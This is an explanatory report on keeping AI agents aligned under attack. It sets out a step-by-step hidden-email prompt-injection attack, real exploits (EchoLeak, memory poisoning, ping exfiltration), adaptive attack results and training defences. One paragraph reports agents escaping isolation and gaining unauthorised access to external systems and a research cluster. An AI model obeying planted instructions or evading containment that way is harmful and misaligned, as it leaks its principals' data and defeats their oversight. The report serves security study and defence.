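# Architectural Properties That Keep AI Systems Aligned Under Attack

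## What does it mean for an AI system to stay aligned under attack?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a file store or a web browser, so that it can work through a task in steps instead of only answering a question. Companies use agents to write software, handle correspondence and search the web. This work exposes agents to text from strangers, some of whom write it to take control of the agent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that targeted both the human recipient and, through hidden instructions, the recipient's AI assistant. Researchers in computer security and machine learning are trying to establish which properties keep an agent doing its assigned work and following its rules when it is under attack.

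### The parts of an agent

An imaginary office assistant reads web pages and employees' email, keeps notes from one day to the next, and sends messages on their behalf. The company has given it one firm rule, that contracts must never leave the company.

The model at the centre of the system is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Everything it works from has to be in its context, which is the text it receives before producing its next step. For the office assistant, the context is a single sequence containing the company's rules, the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools, the emails fetched so far and the results of earlier steps.

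Ordinary software, called the harness, assembles that sequence. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "agent = model + harness", where the harness is everything except the model. The harness runs a loop. It passes the context to the model, whose output names an action, such as searching the mailbox. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the task is done. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) observes that without the loop, the system would answer once and stop. The tools are the actions the harness can carry out for the model. Persistent memory consists of notes that the harness saves in one session and adds to the context in later ones.

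The model produces text that requests an email, and the harness sends it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes the harness as controlling which information enters the context and how the model's output turns into operations. Ordinary software can therefore intervene at either point, and much of the work on defences depends on this.

### A narrow meaning of "aligned"

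The study of attacks needs a narrower definition of "aligned" than having good values, which is what the word often means in wider debates about AI. Here, an agent is aligned when it pursues the objective set by someone with the authority to set it, within the constraints that came with it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, calls nearly the same property goal integrity, meaning that the agent pursues its authorised objective and constraints "without adversarial redirection". An assistant told to summarise an inbox without sharing its contents fails this test if it writes the summary but also forwards a contract. It also fails if it refuses to open any mail, so a defence that blocks everything does not keep an agent aligned.

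Someone has to decide what an AI system is authorised to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, assigns that decision to a user, administrator or developer, whose policy outside content cannot widen. For example, an assistant may take a delivery date it needs from a supplier's email, but the email cannot give it permission to send the supplier a file.

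This definition doesn't consider whether the objective is good, so an assistant that faithfully sends out fraudulent invoices for its employer meets it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, likewise separate authorisation security from overall safety, because a user who may send email can still send harmful email. The definition also takes the rules as written, and written rules are often wrong. For example, the office assistant's rule forbids sending a contract to the other party, even when they need to sign it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the match between a formal policy and what people meant by it as an open research problem.

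The narrow meaning is testable because one can write down the goal and the rules, attack the agent, and look at what it did.

### What an attacker can reach

The most obvious way in is the user's own message. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call an attack a jailbreak when the user is working against the intentions of the model's designer. An employee who tries to talk the office assistant into mailing out a contract is doing something similar, against the company's rule. This attacker sees every reply and can try again at leisure. (Some writers, Baek and colleagues among them, also speak of "direct prompt injection" when someone types in instructions meant to override the governing ones.)

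The kind of prompt injection that matters most for agents comes from a third party who works against the user. The attacker plants text in an email, web page or file, and the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker needs no account or password, only a way to get text in front of the agent. The same access also lets the attacker manipulate evidence without giving any instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how false prices on a web page can steer a purchasing recommendation, with no planted command for a filter to detect.

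Access to memory makes an attack last. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which a document or website could plant instructions in the "Memories" feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS, and the app would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

Whoever writes a tool's description or supplies its results can put text into the context, much as the sender of an email can. The tools also limit how much damage an attack can do. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority tricks it into using its own. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled the tools directly. Bhattarai and Vu single out three conditions that together they call the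 "lethal trifecta": untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to act on the outside world. The office assistant meets all three. Removing its ability to send mail would not be enough to eliminate the third, because a request for a web address can carry data too, as in the ChatGPT attack, which used the address of an invisible image.

Some attackers tamper with the training data or the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. They can install a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant in ordinary tests and appears in response to a particular trigger. Others may gain access to the harness, and an attacker who can rewrite the software that checks actions can remove the checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore defines a "trusted computing base", which consists of the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the checking software.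 These must all work correctly for any guarantee to hold.

### One planted instruction, step by step

Suppose a competitor wants to see a contract between the company and one of its suppliers.

1. The competitor sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Below the signature, in white type on a white background, is a passage addressed to AI assistants.
2. The next morning the employee asks the office assistant to summarise the overnight mail.
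3. The harness fetches the messages and adds their text to the context, after the company's rules and the employee's request. The white type is now as plain as everything else, since the context holds the words without their colour.
4. The model produces its next step from the whole sequence. The planted passage presents the competitor's errand as something that must happen before the summary can go ahead, a framing that Nasr and colleagues describe as common. If the attack works, the model's output is a request to search the file store for the contract.
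5. The harness runs the search and adds the contract to the context. The model's next output is a request to send it to an outside address, and the harness sends it.
6. The model writes the summary. The employee sees nothing odd.

The assistant failed at the fourth step, when it treated the competitor's text as an instruction. It had permission to search files and send mail, and no password leaked or program crashed. David C explains that a language model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The harness can label each passage by its source, but Bhattarai and Vu point out that these labels are also tokens, which an attacker can imitate. Databases once had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data through separate channels. David C thinks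 there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely.

An attacker does not need to pick a victim. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies a model) that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) documents a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant, through which a single crafted email could extract company data without anyone clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection.

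### Enforced properties and trained tendencies

The company can implement its contract rule in two ways. It can write the rule into the context and rely on the model's training to make it follow such rules. This produces a trained tendency, meaning that the model usually follows the rule but isn't guaranteed to do so on any given input. Alternatively, the company's engineers can add a check to the harness that inspects each outgoing message and blocks any that would send a contract to an outside address. This produces an enforced property, which holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the software and its policy are correct.

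The checking component is a reference monitor. In Bhattarai and Vu's version the model proposes an action from a fixed list. A deterministic function σ, with no language model inside it, then decides:

σ(action, parameters, circumstances) = allow or deny

The circumstances include the user's identity and the data's security labels. Trusted code makes the real tool call only after σ returns "allow". The theorem is that if σ is correct and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that σ denies. It is appealing because it nearly restates the design and assumes nothing about how the model behaves, so a more persuasive email doesn't help the attacker get past σ.

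*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) explains that rewards and penalties during training allow trade-offs and do not guarantee compliance on future inputs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly concludes that training agents to be safe makes unsafe actions less likely but cannot rule them out.

Making failures less likely helps a great deal against accidents. If one email in a thousand confused the assistant, most companies would accept that. An attacker, however, searches for that email. Even an attacker who keeps trying without learning from failures, with an independent 0.1% chance per attempt, would succeed at least once in a thousand attempts with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

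Bhattarai and Vu make the stronger claim that any separation of commands from data which a model learns from content alone can be forged, because the attacker writes in the same medium that the model judges. They only sketch a proof, and its conclusion is that some text succeeds with non-zero probability, which could be one in two or one in a trillion. The claim rules out a guarantee that the separation will hold, but experiments are needed to measure how often a trained model fails.

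The weak point of an enforced property is its proviso. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had let the network command "ping" run without approval. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookups that ping performs. Similarly, if the office assistant's check inspects only attachments, the model can still send the contract's clauses by copying them into the body of a message. Many other rules can't be enforced this way because "sensitive" and "harmful" have no exact definition that a program could apply, and no simple check can establish that a summary is fair. For such rules, a trained tendency may be the only protection available.

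### Attack success rate and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually report resistance to attack as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim. The rate depends on how that aim is defined. In the example above, counting a search for the contract as success will give a rate at least as high as counting success only when the contract arrives outside.

The choice of attempts matters more. Many tests replay a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead revises the text against the particular defence under test. The attacker tries several candidate texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, changes the best ones and repeats the process. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a version in which a second language model writes the attack, reads the target's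 reply and revises the attack, all without needing access to the target's internals. An outsider who never sees the office assistant's replies could still refine an attack on another copy of the same product.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much this changes. Two of the twelve defences they tested work through the wording of the context. One marks off the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Across all twelve defences, most attack success rates exceeded 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The researchers gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much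 computing power it would take.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show a similar gap in a newer model. On a fixed set of injections that the testing company Gray Swan selected from public competitions, the attacker's chance of success in coding tasks was 0.3% after 15 tries. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on Fable 5.1. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 200 tries in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic adds that real attackers seldom know their target so well or get so many tries without detection. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, the figures fell to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. The scenario count matters more to a company that could lose a contract through a single successful attack.

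## Which properties have been proposed as requirements?

Since late 2025, several research groups have published lists of properties that a company could demand of the office assistant before deploying it. The lists overlap, but they support claims of different strength. A set of properties is sufficient if any agent with all of them is secure, and a property is necessary if no agent without it is secure. The word "must" can express either claim, and an argument for one often doesn't support the other.

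### What an agent reads, decides, sends and runs

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare agents to compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler is correct when the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes. An agent turns a request in ordinary language into tool calls, and they want those calls to reflect the user's intent just as faithfully. They trace attacks to the untrusted data an agent reads and the untrusted tools it runs, and derive four properties that must all hold together.

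Instruction Integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The office assistant violates it when it obeys the white text in the competitor's email. Users may delegate. If a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, for example, the recipe's steps count as authorised within the scope of that instruction.

Data Flow Integrity concerns the information that goes into tool calls. It requires software to mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, keep the marks from one session to the next, and block any call that would send the data somewhere it may not go. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. A line planted in a log file makes the agent add secret settings to the report. The user asked for the email and it reaches the right person, but it contains data that should not have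 been sent.

Judgment Integrity covers decisions that need no forbidden action at all. An agent reviewing a scientific paper might raise its score because the paper includes a sentence about how highly leading experts regard it. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent has to read, δ some planted text that does not change the right answer, and J the agent's decision. The requirement is

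J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ stands for inserting the planted text. The decision has to be the same with the boast as without it.

Tool Integrity requires every add-on, plugin or script to perform only its declared functions. An image generator violates this requirement if it contains hidden code that copies the user's login key to a remote server.

Qu and colleagues then rated eleven existing defences against the four properties and found that none fully enforces all four. CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request so that outside text cannot change it, was the only one they rated as fully enforcing both Instruction and Data Flow Integrity, but it does not address the other two properties. IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw, built for the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, have some mechanism for each property, but these are mostly filters and rules that an attacker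 might get around. None of the eleven provably enforces Judgment Integrity or Tool Integrity. The researchers analysed the designs but did not attack the systems, so the ratings show what each defence could guarantee if implemented correctly.

Combining defences helps only up to a point. A system can still run a malicious tool even when it chooses the right one for the task, and confining the tool doesn't prevent the system from running it for the wrong reason. Even running CaMeL inside a strong sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) would not protect the reviewer from flattery.

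Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a more formal account. (The two papers share an author, Dawn Song, so their overlap is not independent confirmation.) They start from the observation that an instruction to delete a file may be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why. A filter that looks only at the words cannot tell the difference. They count an action as secure when four conditions hold:

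- Task alignment: the agent may pursue the user's objective, and its steps so far serve it. A cooking assistant asked to order ingredients fails if it also buys a frying pan that the recipe recommends.
- Action alignment: the step in question serves the objective. The assistant fails if it switches on the microphone to listen for useful remarks about food.
- Source authorization: the instructions behind the step came from authenticated sources.
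- Data isolation: each piece of information goes only where its source has permission to send it. The assistant fails if it mentions one user's grocery budget to another.

Checking these conditions requires information that nobody can yet get from a running model, such as which of its inputs caused it to act. Siu and colleagues use the term "oracles" for functions that would provide this information, and they expect real defences only to approximate them.

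They also state that each condition is necessary and that no smaller set is sufficient, but their combined formula makes source authorization redundant. In the formula, source authorization holds if the source is authenticated *or* the action serves the user's objective. They added the second option so that an agent could follow a recipe from an unknown website. Action alignment already requires the action to serve the objective, so any action that passes that test also passes the source test. (In logic, "A and (B or A)" is equivalent to A.) In their own example, a recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876" and the assistant obeys. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but they also stipulate that the purchase serves the user's objective, so the formula allows it. A repair would have to specify which choices the user has delegated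 to the recipe. Qu and colleagues' phrase about delegated scope refers to the same problem but doesn't solve it.

The two accounts differ most on tools. Siu and colleagues treat a tampered tool as a failure of task alignment because it feeds false results into the task's record. Their conditions would miss an image generator that returns the requested picture while stealing a login key, since the record would look normal.

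### What the surrounding software has to guarantee

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes its list from decades of work on operating systems, browsers and networks. Its five principles mostly concern the software and people around the model:

- Least privilege: each component gets only the permissions its task needs.
- Tamper resistance: attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base, meaning the checking software, its policy and whatever they depend on.
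- Complete mediation: the reference monitor checks every request, with no exceptions.
- Secure information flow: sensitive data cannot reach untrusted places, even by indirect routes.
- Allowance for human error: the design expects people to click through permission prompts, misconfigure policies and write bugs.

The researchers matched these principles to eleven real attacks on agents, including attacks on Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Code and the coding agent Devin. All eleven involved a failure of secure information flow. Six involved excess privilege, three incomplete mediation, two tampering and two human error. (In the text they also blame excess privilege for the attack on ChatGPT's memory, which their summary table leaves out, so the count could be seven.)

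The exercise shows that old principles describe new failures well. It is weaker evidence that following them would have stopped the attacks, because the researchers chose the cases and assigned the principles afterwards, and "secure information flow" is broad enough to fit almost any data theft. None of the principles corresponds to Judgment Integrity, because they govern how an agent interacts with its tools, not whether its opinions are sound.

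*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument, based on when each check can take place. In its example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, to bring water if needed and not to disturb anyone who is resting. Before the robot moves, a "user layer" can compare its plan with the request and the rules, and reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. That layer cannot detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. An "operational layer" blocks that visit once the sensors report the closure. A "functional layer" works while the robot is moving and handles events such as a resident stepping into the corridor.

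Each layer relies on what the one before it guarantees, so the probability of a safe run is a product:

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given that) × P(functional layer holds, given both)

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is about 0.857, so three fairly reliable layers would still leave roughly one run in seven unsafe. Nobody measured these values on a real robot. Bensalem and colleagues consider estimating them an open problem, partly because several layers may use the same language model and so fail together.

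### Goals and memory that last

An agent that takes each step correctly may still go wrong over a month of work, so the taxonomy by Baek and colleagues includes state and knowledge integrity as well as goal integrity. Goal integrity is close to what this report means by "aligned". State and knowledge integrity is the protection of observations, memory and shared records against unauthorised changes. If an attacker plants a note in the office assistant's memory saying that a competitor's address belongs to the company's lawyers, the assistant may send the lawyers' copy of a contract to the competitor while still pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

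Baek and colleagues name four more properties. An agent's actions should stay within its delegated authority, even when it combines several tools. It should weigh information by who supplied it. People should be able to observe consequential actions and stop them. A machine that moves should not hurt anyone. The researchers use these properties to classify attacks and do not claim the list is complete.

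In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) proposes goal persistence, which has three criteria. The system must keep its declared objectives across changes of topic and between sessions until it completes or openly revises them, put accuracy and safety ahead of pleasing the user, and acknowledge and record any necessary change of objective. In Natangelo's example, a user remarks that vaccines cause autism, and the model replies that there are debates when it should give the evidence. The pressure on the model is social, and the example involves no planted instruction. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments.

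| Proposal | Properties | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Instruction, Data Flow, Judgment and Tool Integrity | The four together are sufficient | Argument by cases over an agent's steps |
| Siu and colleagues | Task alignment, action alignment, source authorization, data isolation | Each is necessary; sufficiency unproved | Attacks described in 87 papers |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Least privilege, tamper resistance, complete mediation, secure information flow, allowance for human error | Enforcing them would prevent many attacks | Eleven real attacks |
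| Bensalem and colleagues | Separate checks before acting, after observing the world, and during motion | Three layers are the minimum | Proof from three stated demands |
| Baek and colleagues | Integrity of goals, of state and knowledge, of actions and authorization, and of interaction and trust; oversight; physical safety | Criteria for describing attacks | Review of 66 studies |
| Natangelo | Goal persistence, plus memory, self-correction, stable style and positions, stable role | Each is necessary for a continuous identity, none sufficient | Conceptual argument |

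### Are the four integrity properties enough?

Only Qu and colleagues argue that the properties they propose are sufficient. They reason that at any step, an agent is either reading data and reaching a decision, choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, or running the tool. Judgment Integrity protects the decision, Instruction Integrity the choice of tool, Data Flow Integrity the arguments, and Tool Integrity the tool's execution. Because the four properties cover every step, Qu and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot corrupt an agent that has all of them.

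The argument works only if each property fully covers its case, and Judgment Integrity does not. Its equation applies only to planted text that leaves the right answer unchanged. Xu and colleagues described false prices on a web page that steer an agent's purchasing advice. A careful human buyer with only that page to go on would change their mind too, so on a natural reading the false price is relevant evidence, and the agent can follow it without violating the equation. The other three properties don't help, since the page contains no instruction, no secret leaks and every tool works as intended.

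Memory raises the same difficulty. Instruction Integrity in principle still covers a planted command after a month in storage, provided that the harness has recorded where the command came from. False facts are harder to handle. Siu and colleagues imagine a malicious document that leads an agent to store the statement that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights. When Alice later asks for a database, the request comes from an authenticated user. Only a rule about data flow could stop the agent, and only if the software keeps its list of permissions outside the agent's memory. The cases also leave out accidents. If compaction drops the rule about contracts from the office assistant's notes, the assistant may break it without an attacker.

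Qu and colleagues do not account for attacks on training. They hold that agents face exactly two sources of trouble, data and tools, and their definition of Tool Integrity lists skills, plugins and scripts but not the model. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase in the user's request would corrupt the agent's decisions with no untrusted data present. The agent would still satisfy the equation, because its decision would be equally bad with and without the planted text. Siu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* handles this better because it treats the model as untrusted from the start. Its argument therefore also holds for a backdoored model, but only for actions that the reference monitor can check.

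All of these schemes have trouble when several agents work together. If one agent hands a task to another, the recipient has to treat the message either as an instruction from an authenticated user, which it isn't, or as untrusted data, which the recipient is not allowed to obey. Siu and colleagues leave the problem open. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer to trace each instruction back through the chain of agents to a verified person, and call it their most urgent extension.

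The user can also be the attacker. Qu and colleagues measure security against the user's intent, so when an employee tells the office assistant to mail out a contract, the request satisfies Instruction Integrity. Again, only a data-flow rule would block it. Siu and colleagues handle this case better because their task alignment also includes the developer's limits.

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their proposed properties are sufficient, and one of their examples shows why such a proof is hard. An agent copies a sensitive file into a project folder and later makes the folder readable to everyone. Each step may serve the task, but together they expose the file.

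### Is each property necessary?

A single system that is safe without a property shows that the property is not necessary for safety. Such systems are easy to construct. Suppose the office assistant can only read the day's mail and show the employee a plain-text summary, with no other tools and no memory. A planted instruction may fool it completely, but it still cannot send a contract outside the company. Instruction Integrity is therefore not necessary for keeping the company's rule. The summary may still be false, however, and the assistant would then fail at its task, which is the other requirement of alignment. A property can therefore be necessary for one outcome but not for another, and the papers seldom specify which outcome their claims concern.

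The same assistant doesn't need marks on sensitive data, because it has nowhere to send the data. Qu and colleagues' definition of Data Flow Integrity requires one particular mechanism, though there are usually other ways to get the same result.

Judgment Integrity is too strict because it requires exact equality. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a reviewer might score the same paper 6 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday, and fail the requirement even when nobody is attacking it. The property is also too loose, since a reviewer that gives every paper a 7 satisfies it. A usable version would have to be statistical and would need a separate test of whether the decisions are good. Qu and colleagues accept that the property is hard to formalise and that the whole set of properties is an ideal. They reply that naming the gap is useful because existing defences overlook it.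 That seems right, but it supports Judgment Integrity more as a research goal than as a requirement anyone could check before deployment.

Of the five systems principles, complete mediation comes closest to being strictly necessary, at least for an enforced property, because the guarantee doesn't cover any route around the reference monitor. By contrast, an assistant with far too many permissions may run for years without harm if no attacker ever reaches it, though that would be luck, and the company using it would have had no grounds for confidence beforehand.

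The title of Bensalem and colleagues' paper makes the strongest claim of necessity, and their proof relies on three requirements. Someone must authorise the plan before execution, because physical actions are generally irreversible. The system must also observe its surroundings instead of assuming them, and check its motion while moving. They show that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of these requirements or carries out the three stages inside a single component.

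Both halves of that conclusion are questionable. They dismiss worst-case limits as too conservative for practical use, but a robot too light and slow to injure anyone needs no check on its motion, and some care homes might accept the slowness. An assistant that only drafts text for a person to approve has no motion to check either. They also count a single component that runs all three checks as three hidden layers, so no counterexample of that kind could refute them. Keeping layers apart is still useful in practice because an auditor can then measure how often each one fails.

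Natangelo's requirements concern identity, but an agent can be secure without an identity. If the harness wipes the office assistant's memory after every task and supplies the rules again each time, the assistant carries no goal between sessions, but it may still keep every contract inside the company.

Most of these counterexamples are safer because they give up an ability, such as sending mail, remembering or acting quickly. A company that wants an assistant with all of its tools cannot use these designs, and that assistant is hard to keep safe without most of the properties.

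### Do safety properties need to withstand an adversary at all?

The discussion so far has assumed an attacker. Few researchers doubt that safety properties must survive deliberate attack in a product open to the public, where hostile users choose the inputs. In discussions of more powerful AI, they disagree about whether the same requirement applies to a system that no outsider is attacking, because the system's own search for good plans might exploit the same weaknesses an attacker would.

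*The Hammer and the Nuke*, an undated essay on a personal website, describes alignment as a problem of adversarial robustness in which the adversary is the advanced AI itself. It calls robustness necessary for alignment but not sufficient. The argument doesn't assume that the AI is malicious. A planner might, for example, search for the plan that gets the highest score from a learned grader meant to recognise plans that produce diamonds. The grader will overrate a few strange plans, and the harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to choose one of them.

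In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI apply this to training. Many alignment methods use a helper model to score or check a main model. When that score is the training signal, the main model is rewarded for exploiting the helper's mistakes. The researchers also doubt that systems will become robust just by becoming more capable. As evidence, they trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The opponent used less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version 97% of the time. Go is a narrow domain, but Go programs are designed specifically to withstand an opponent.

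The essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* takes the opposite view, that robust grading is "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". It argues that the need for a flawless grader comes from building an agent that cares only about the grader's output and not about the intended goal, such as diamonds. An agent that had learned to want diamonds would have no reason to look for plans that fool its own judgement. People work in roughly this way. For example, someone who knows that they lose all sense of money in a casino can decide not to enter one.

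The main disagreement is over what a capable planner searches for. A planner that treats the score as its target will tend to find the score's errors, while one that searches for diamonds and uses its judgement along the way may seldom encounter them. But a strong planner might reach a mistaken plan even without looking for flaws, because the plan counts as a success by its own standards. Both sides argue mainly from hypothetical designs, and the Go result is evidence only that weaknesses exist, which neither side denies.

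FAR.AI's researchers concede that a main system that is aligned but exploitable "would not necessarily pose a danger", and they worry more about exploitable helpers. Their personal estimates are a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that no one ever does. Because of these estimates, the group favours fault tolerance, meaning methods that work even when some of the models involved are vulnerable. A contract check in the harness is a small example.

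Such a check may have to withstand the model as well as the competitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI involving agents working on internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated and to get around limits on their network access. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker was directing them. The incident shows agents finding gaps in their containment while pursuing their assigned tasks, though it does not settle what a well-aligned agent would do.

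## Can a model be trained to ignore instructions planted in what it reads?

The office assistant failed when it mistook a sentence in a competitor's email for an instruction. Checks in the harness can limit what happens after such a mistake. A model that never made the mistake would be better still, because the assistant could read anything and still do only what its employer asked. Researchers have tried marking the untrusted text, training models to give it less authority, and changing how a model represents it internally. All of these methods lower the success rate of known attacks, but attackers who adapted to a particular defence have usually got through.

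### One stream of tokens

A model starts by looking up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding, and all later calculation uses these lists. The word "send" has the same embedding whether the employee typed it or the competitor hid it in an email. Later layers combine each token with the text around it, so the model can tell that a passage belongs to an email, but only by inferring it from this context.

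Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, looked at where in the model that inference happens. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from the numbers inside the open model Llama 3.1 8B, whether a token came from the instructions or from the data. To make the task hard, they replaced the data in half of the examples with text worded as an instruction. In an ordinary model, the classifier could separate the two reliably only after several layers of processing. Even then, the separation does not guarantee that the model will treat instructions and data differently.

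Computer processors handle a similar problem with a "no-execute" bit, which marks a region of memory as data so that the hardware won't run anything stored there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses this comparison to show what language models lack, but it also points out that agents often need to follow instructions they find along the way. A model that ignored every instruction it read would therefore be safer but much less useful. For example, add-ons for agents work by supplying new instructions, and a programmer may want a coding agent to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation.

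### Marking the text and ranking its sources

The easiest remedies to apply change only the wording of the context. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break two of these prompt-based defences: Spotlighting, which puts delimiters around the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material.

One of the successful attacks shows why repeating the user's request helps so little. The planted text imitated an access-control notice and said that posting to a channel required a one-time validation, which consisted of inviting an outsider to the company's Slack workspace. Reading the request a second time gives a model, if anything, more reason to complete a step that seems necessary to fulfill it.

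*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reports a more favourable result for Spotlighting, but it tested jailbreaks, in which the attacker writes the whole message and there is no separate untrusted passage to mark. On the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, Spotlighting cut the success rate of a fixed list of jailbreaks from 34% to 20%. It helped proportionally less against an adaptive attacker with ten attempts per goal, whose success rate was 57%, compared with 74% against the undefended model. Spotlighting also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 9.6% to 12.4%.

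Developers can train the model to rank its sources, rather than relying on wording. Zverev and colleagues credit this idea, known as the instruction hierarchy, to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues. Each part of the context has a priority, with plain data at the bottom, and the model is trained to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. In the office assistant, the company's rule about contracts would outrank an employee's request, which would outrank anything in an email. The ranking also covers an employee who tries to talk the assistant into mailing out a contract, which separating the user's instructions from data does not address.

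Ranking instructions settles conflicts between them, but a careful attacker can avoid creating a conflict. If nobody has told the assistant where it may send summaries, an email asking it to copy the summary to another address doesn't contradict any instruction. The fake access notice went further by appearing to be part of the user's own task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the isolation that an instruction hierarchy provides as "probabilistic at best", which makes it a trained tendency in the sense used here.

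### Training on examples of attacks

StruQ, short for structured queries, combines a fixed input format with training. The harness puts the request in one part of the input and the material to work on in another. Some training examples have instructions planted in the material, and the model learns to treat these instructions as ordinary text and answer the original request.

SecAlign uses preference training for the same purpose. The model learns by comparing two replies to the same poisoned input, rather than from one correct answer. One reply does the user's task and the other obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first kind more probable relative to the second, which directly teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to do.

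Both methods train the model on a sample of attacks, so their value depends on how well it resists attacks outside that sample. *A Layered Input-Output Defense* cites an attack by Pandya and colleagues that broke both methods, with success rates of up to 85 to 95% on prompts that were not used to develop it. It was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker could inspect the model's internals. The attacker used the model's attention, the part of the calculation that determines how strongly each token influences the others, to guide the search for text that worked. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. The office assistant's competitor could do it only if the company had built the assistant on such a model.

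### Rotating the data

ASIDE changes the embeddings themselves. Suppose the model's table E has V rows, one for each token, and each row has d numbers. For a token x, write E[x] for its row. The model then uses

e(x) = E[x] if x is part of an instruction

e(x) = R · E[x] if x is part of the data

where R is a fixed rotation. Zverev and colleagues split the d numbers into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle θ:

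(a, b) → (a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ)

They use θ = 90°, where the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the formula turns (a, b) into (−b, a).

Suppose each token's embedding has only two numbers, and the embedding of "send" is (3, 1). It stays (3, 1) in the employee's request but becomes (−1, 3) in the competitor's email. Both embeddings have length √10, but they are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The change preserves the relations between words. If "forward" is (2, 2), its dot product with "send" is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. In the email, the two words become (−2, 2) and (−1, 3), and their dot product is still (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 2 = 8. The model can therefore reuse most of what it has already learned about how words relate, and the method adds no new numbers to learn.

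The harness decides which tokens to rotate based on where they came from. If a competitor imitates a delimiter or a system message in the email, the harness rotates those tokens too, so nothing written in the email can forge the label. ASIDE enforces the label, but the model's tendency to respect it comes from further training on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with accompanying data, none of them an attack.

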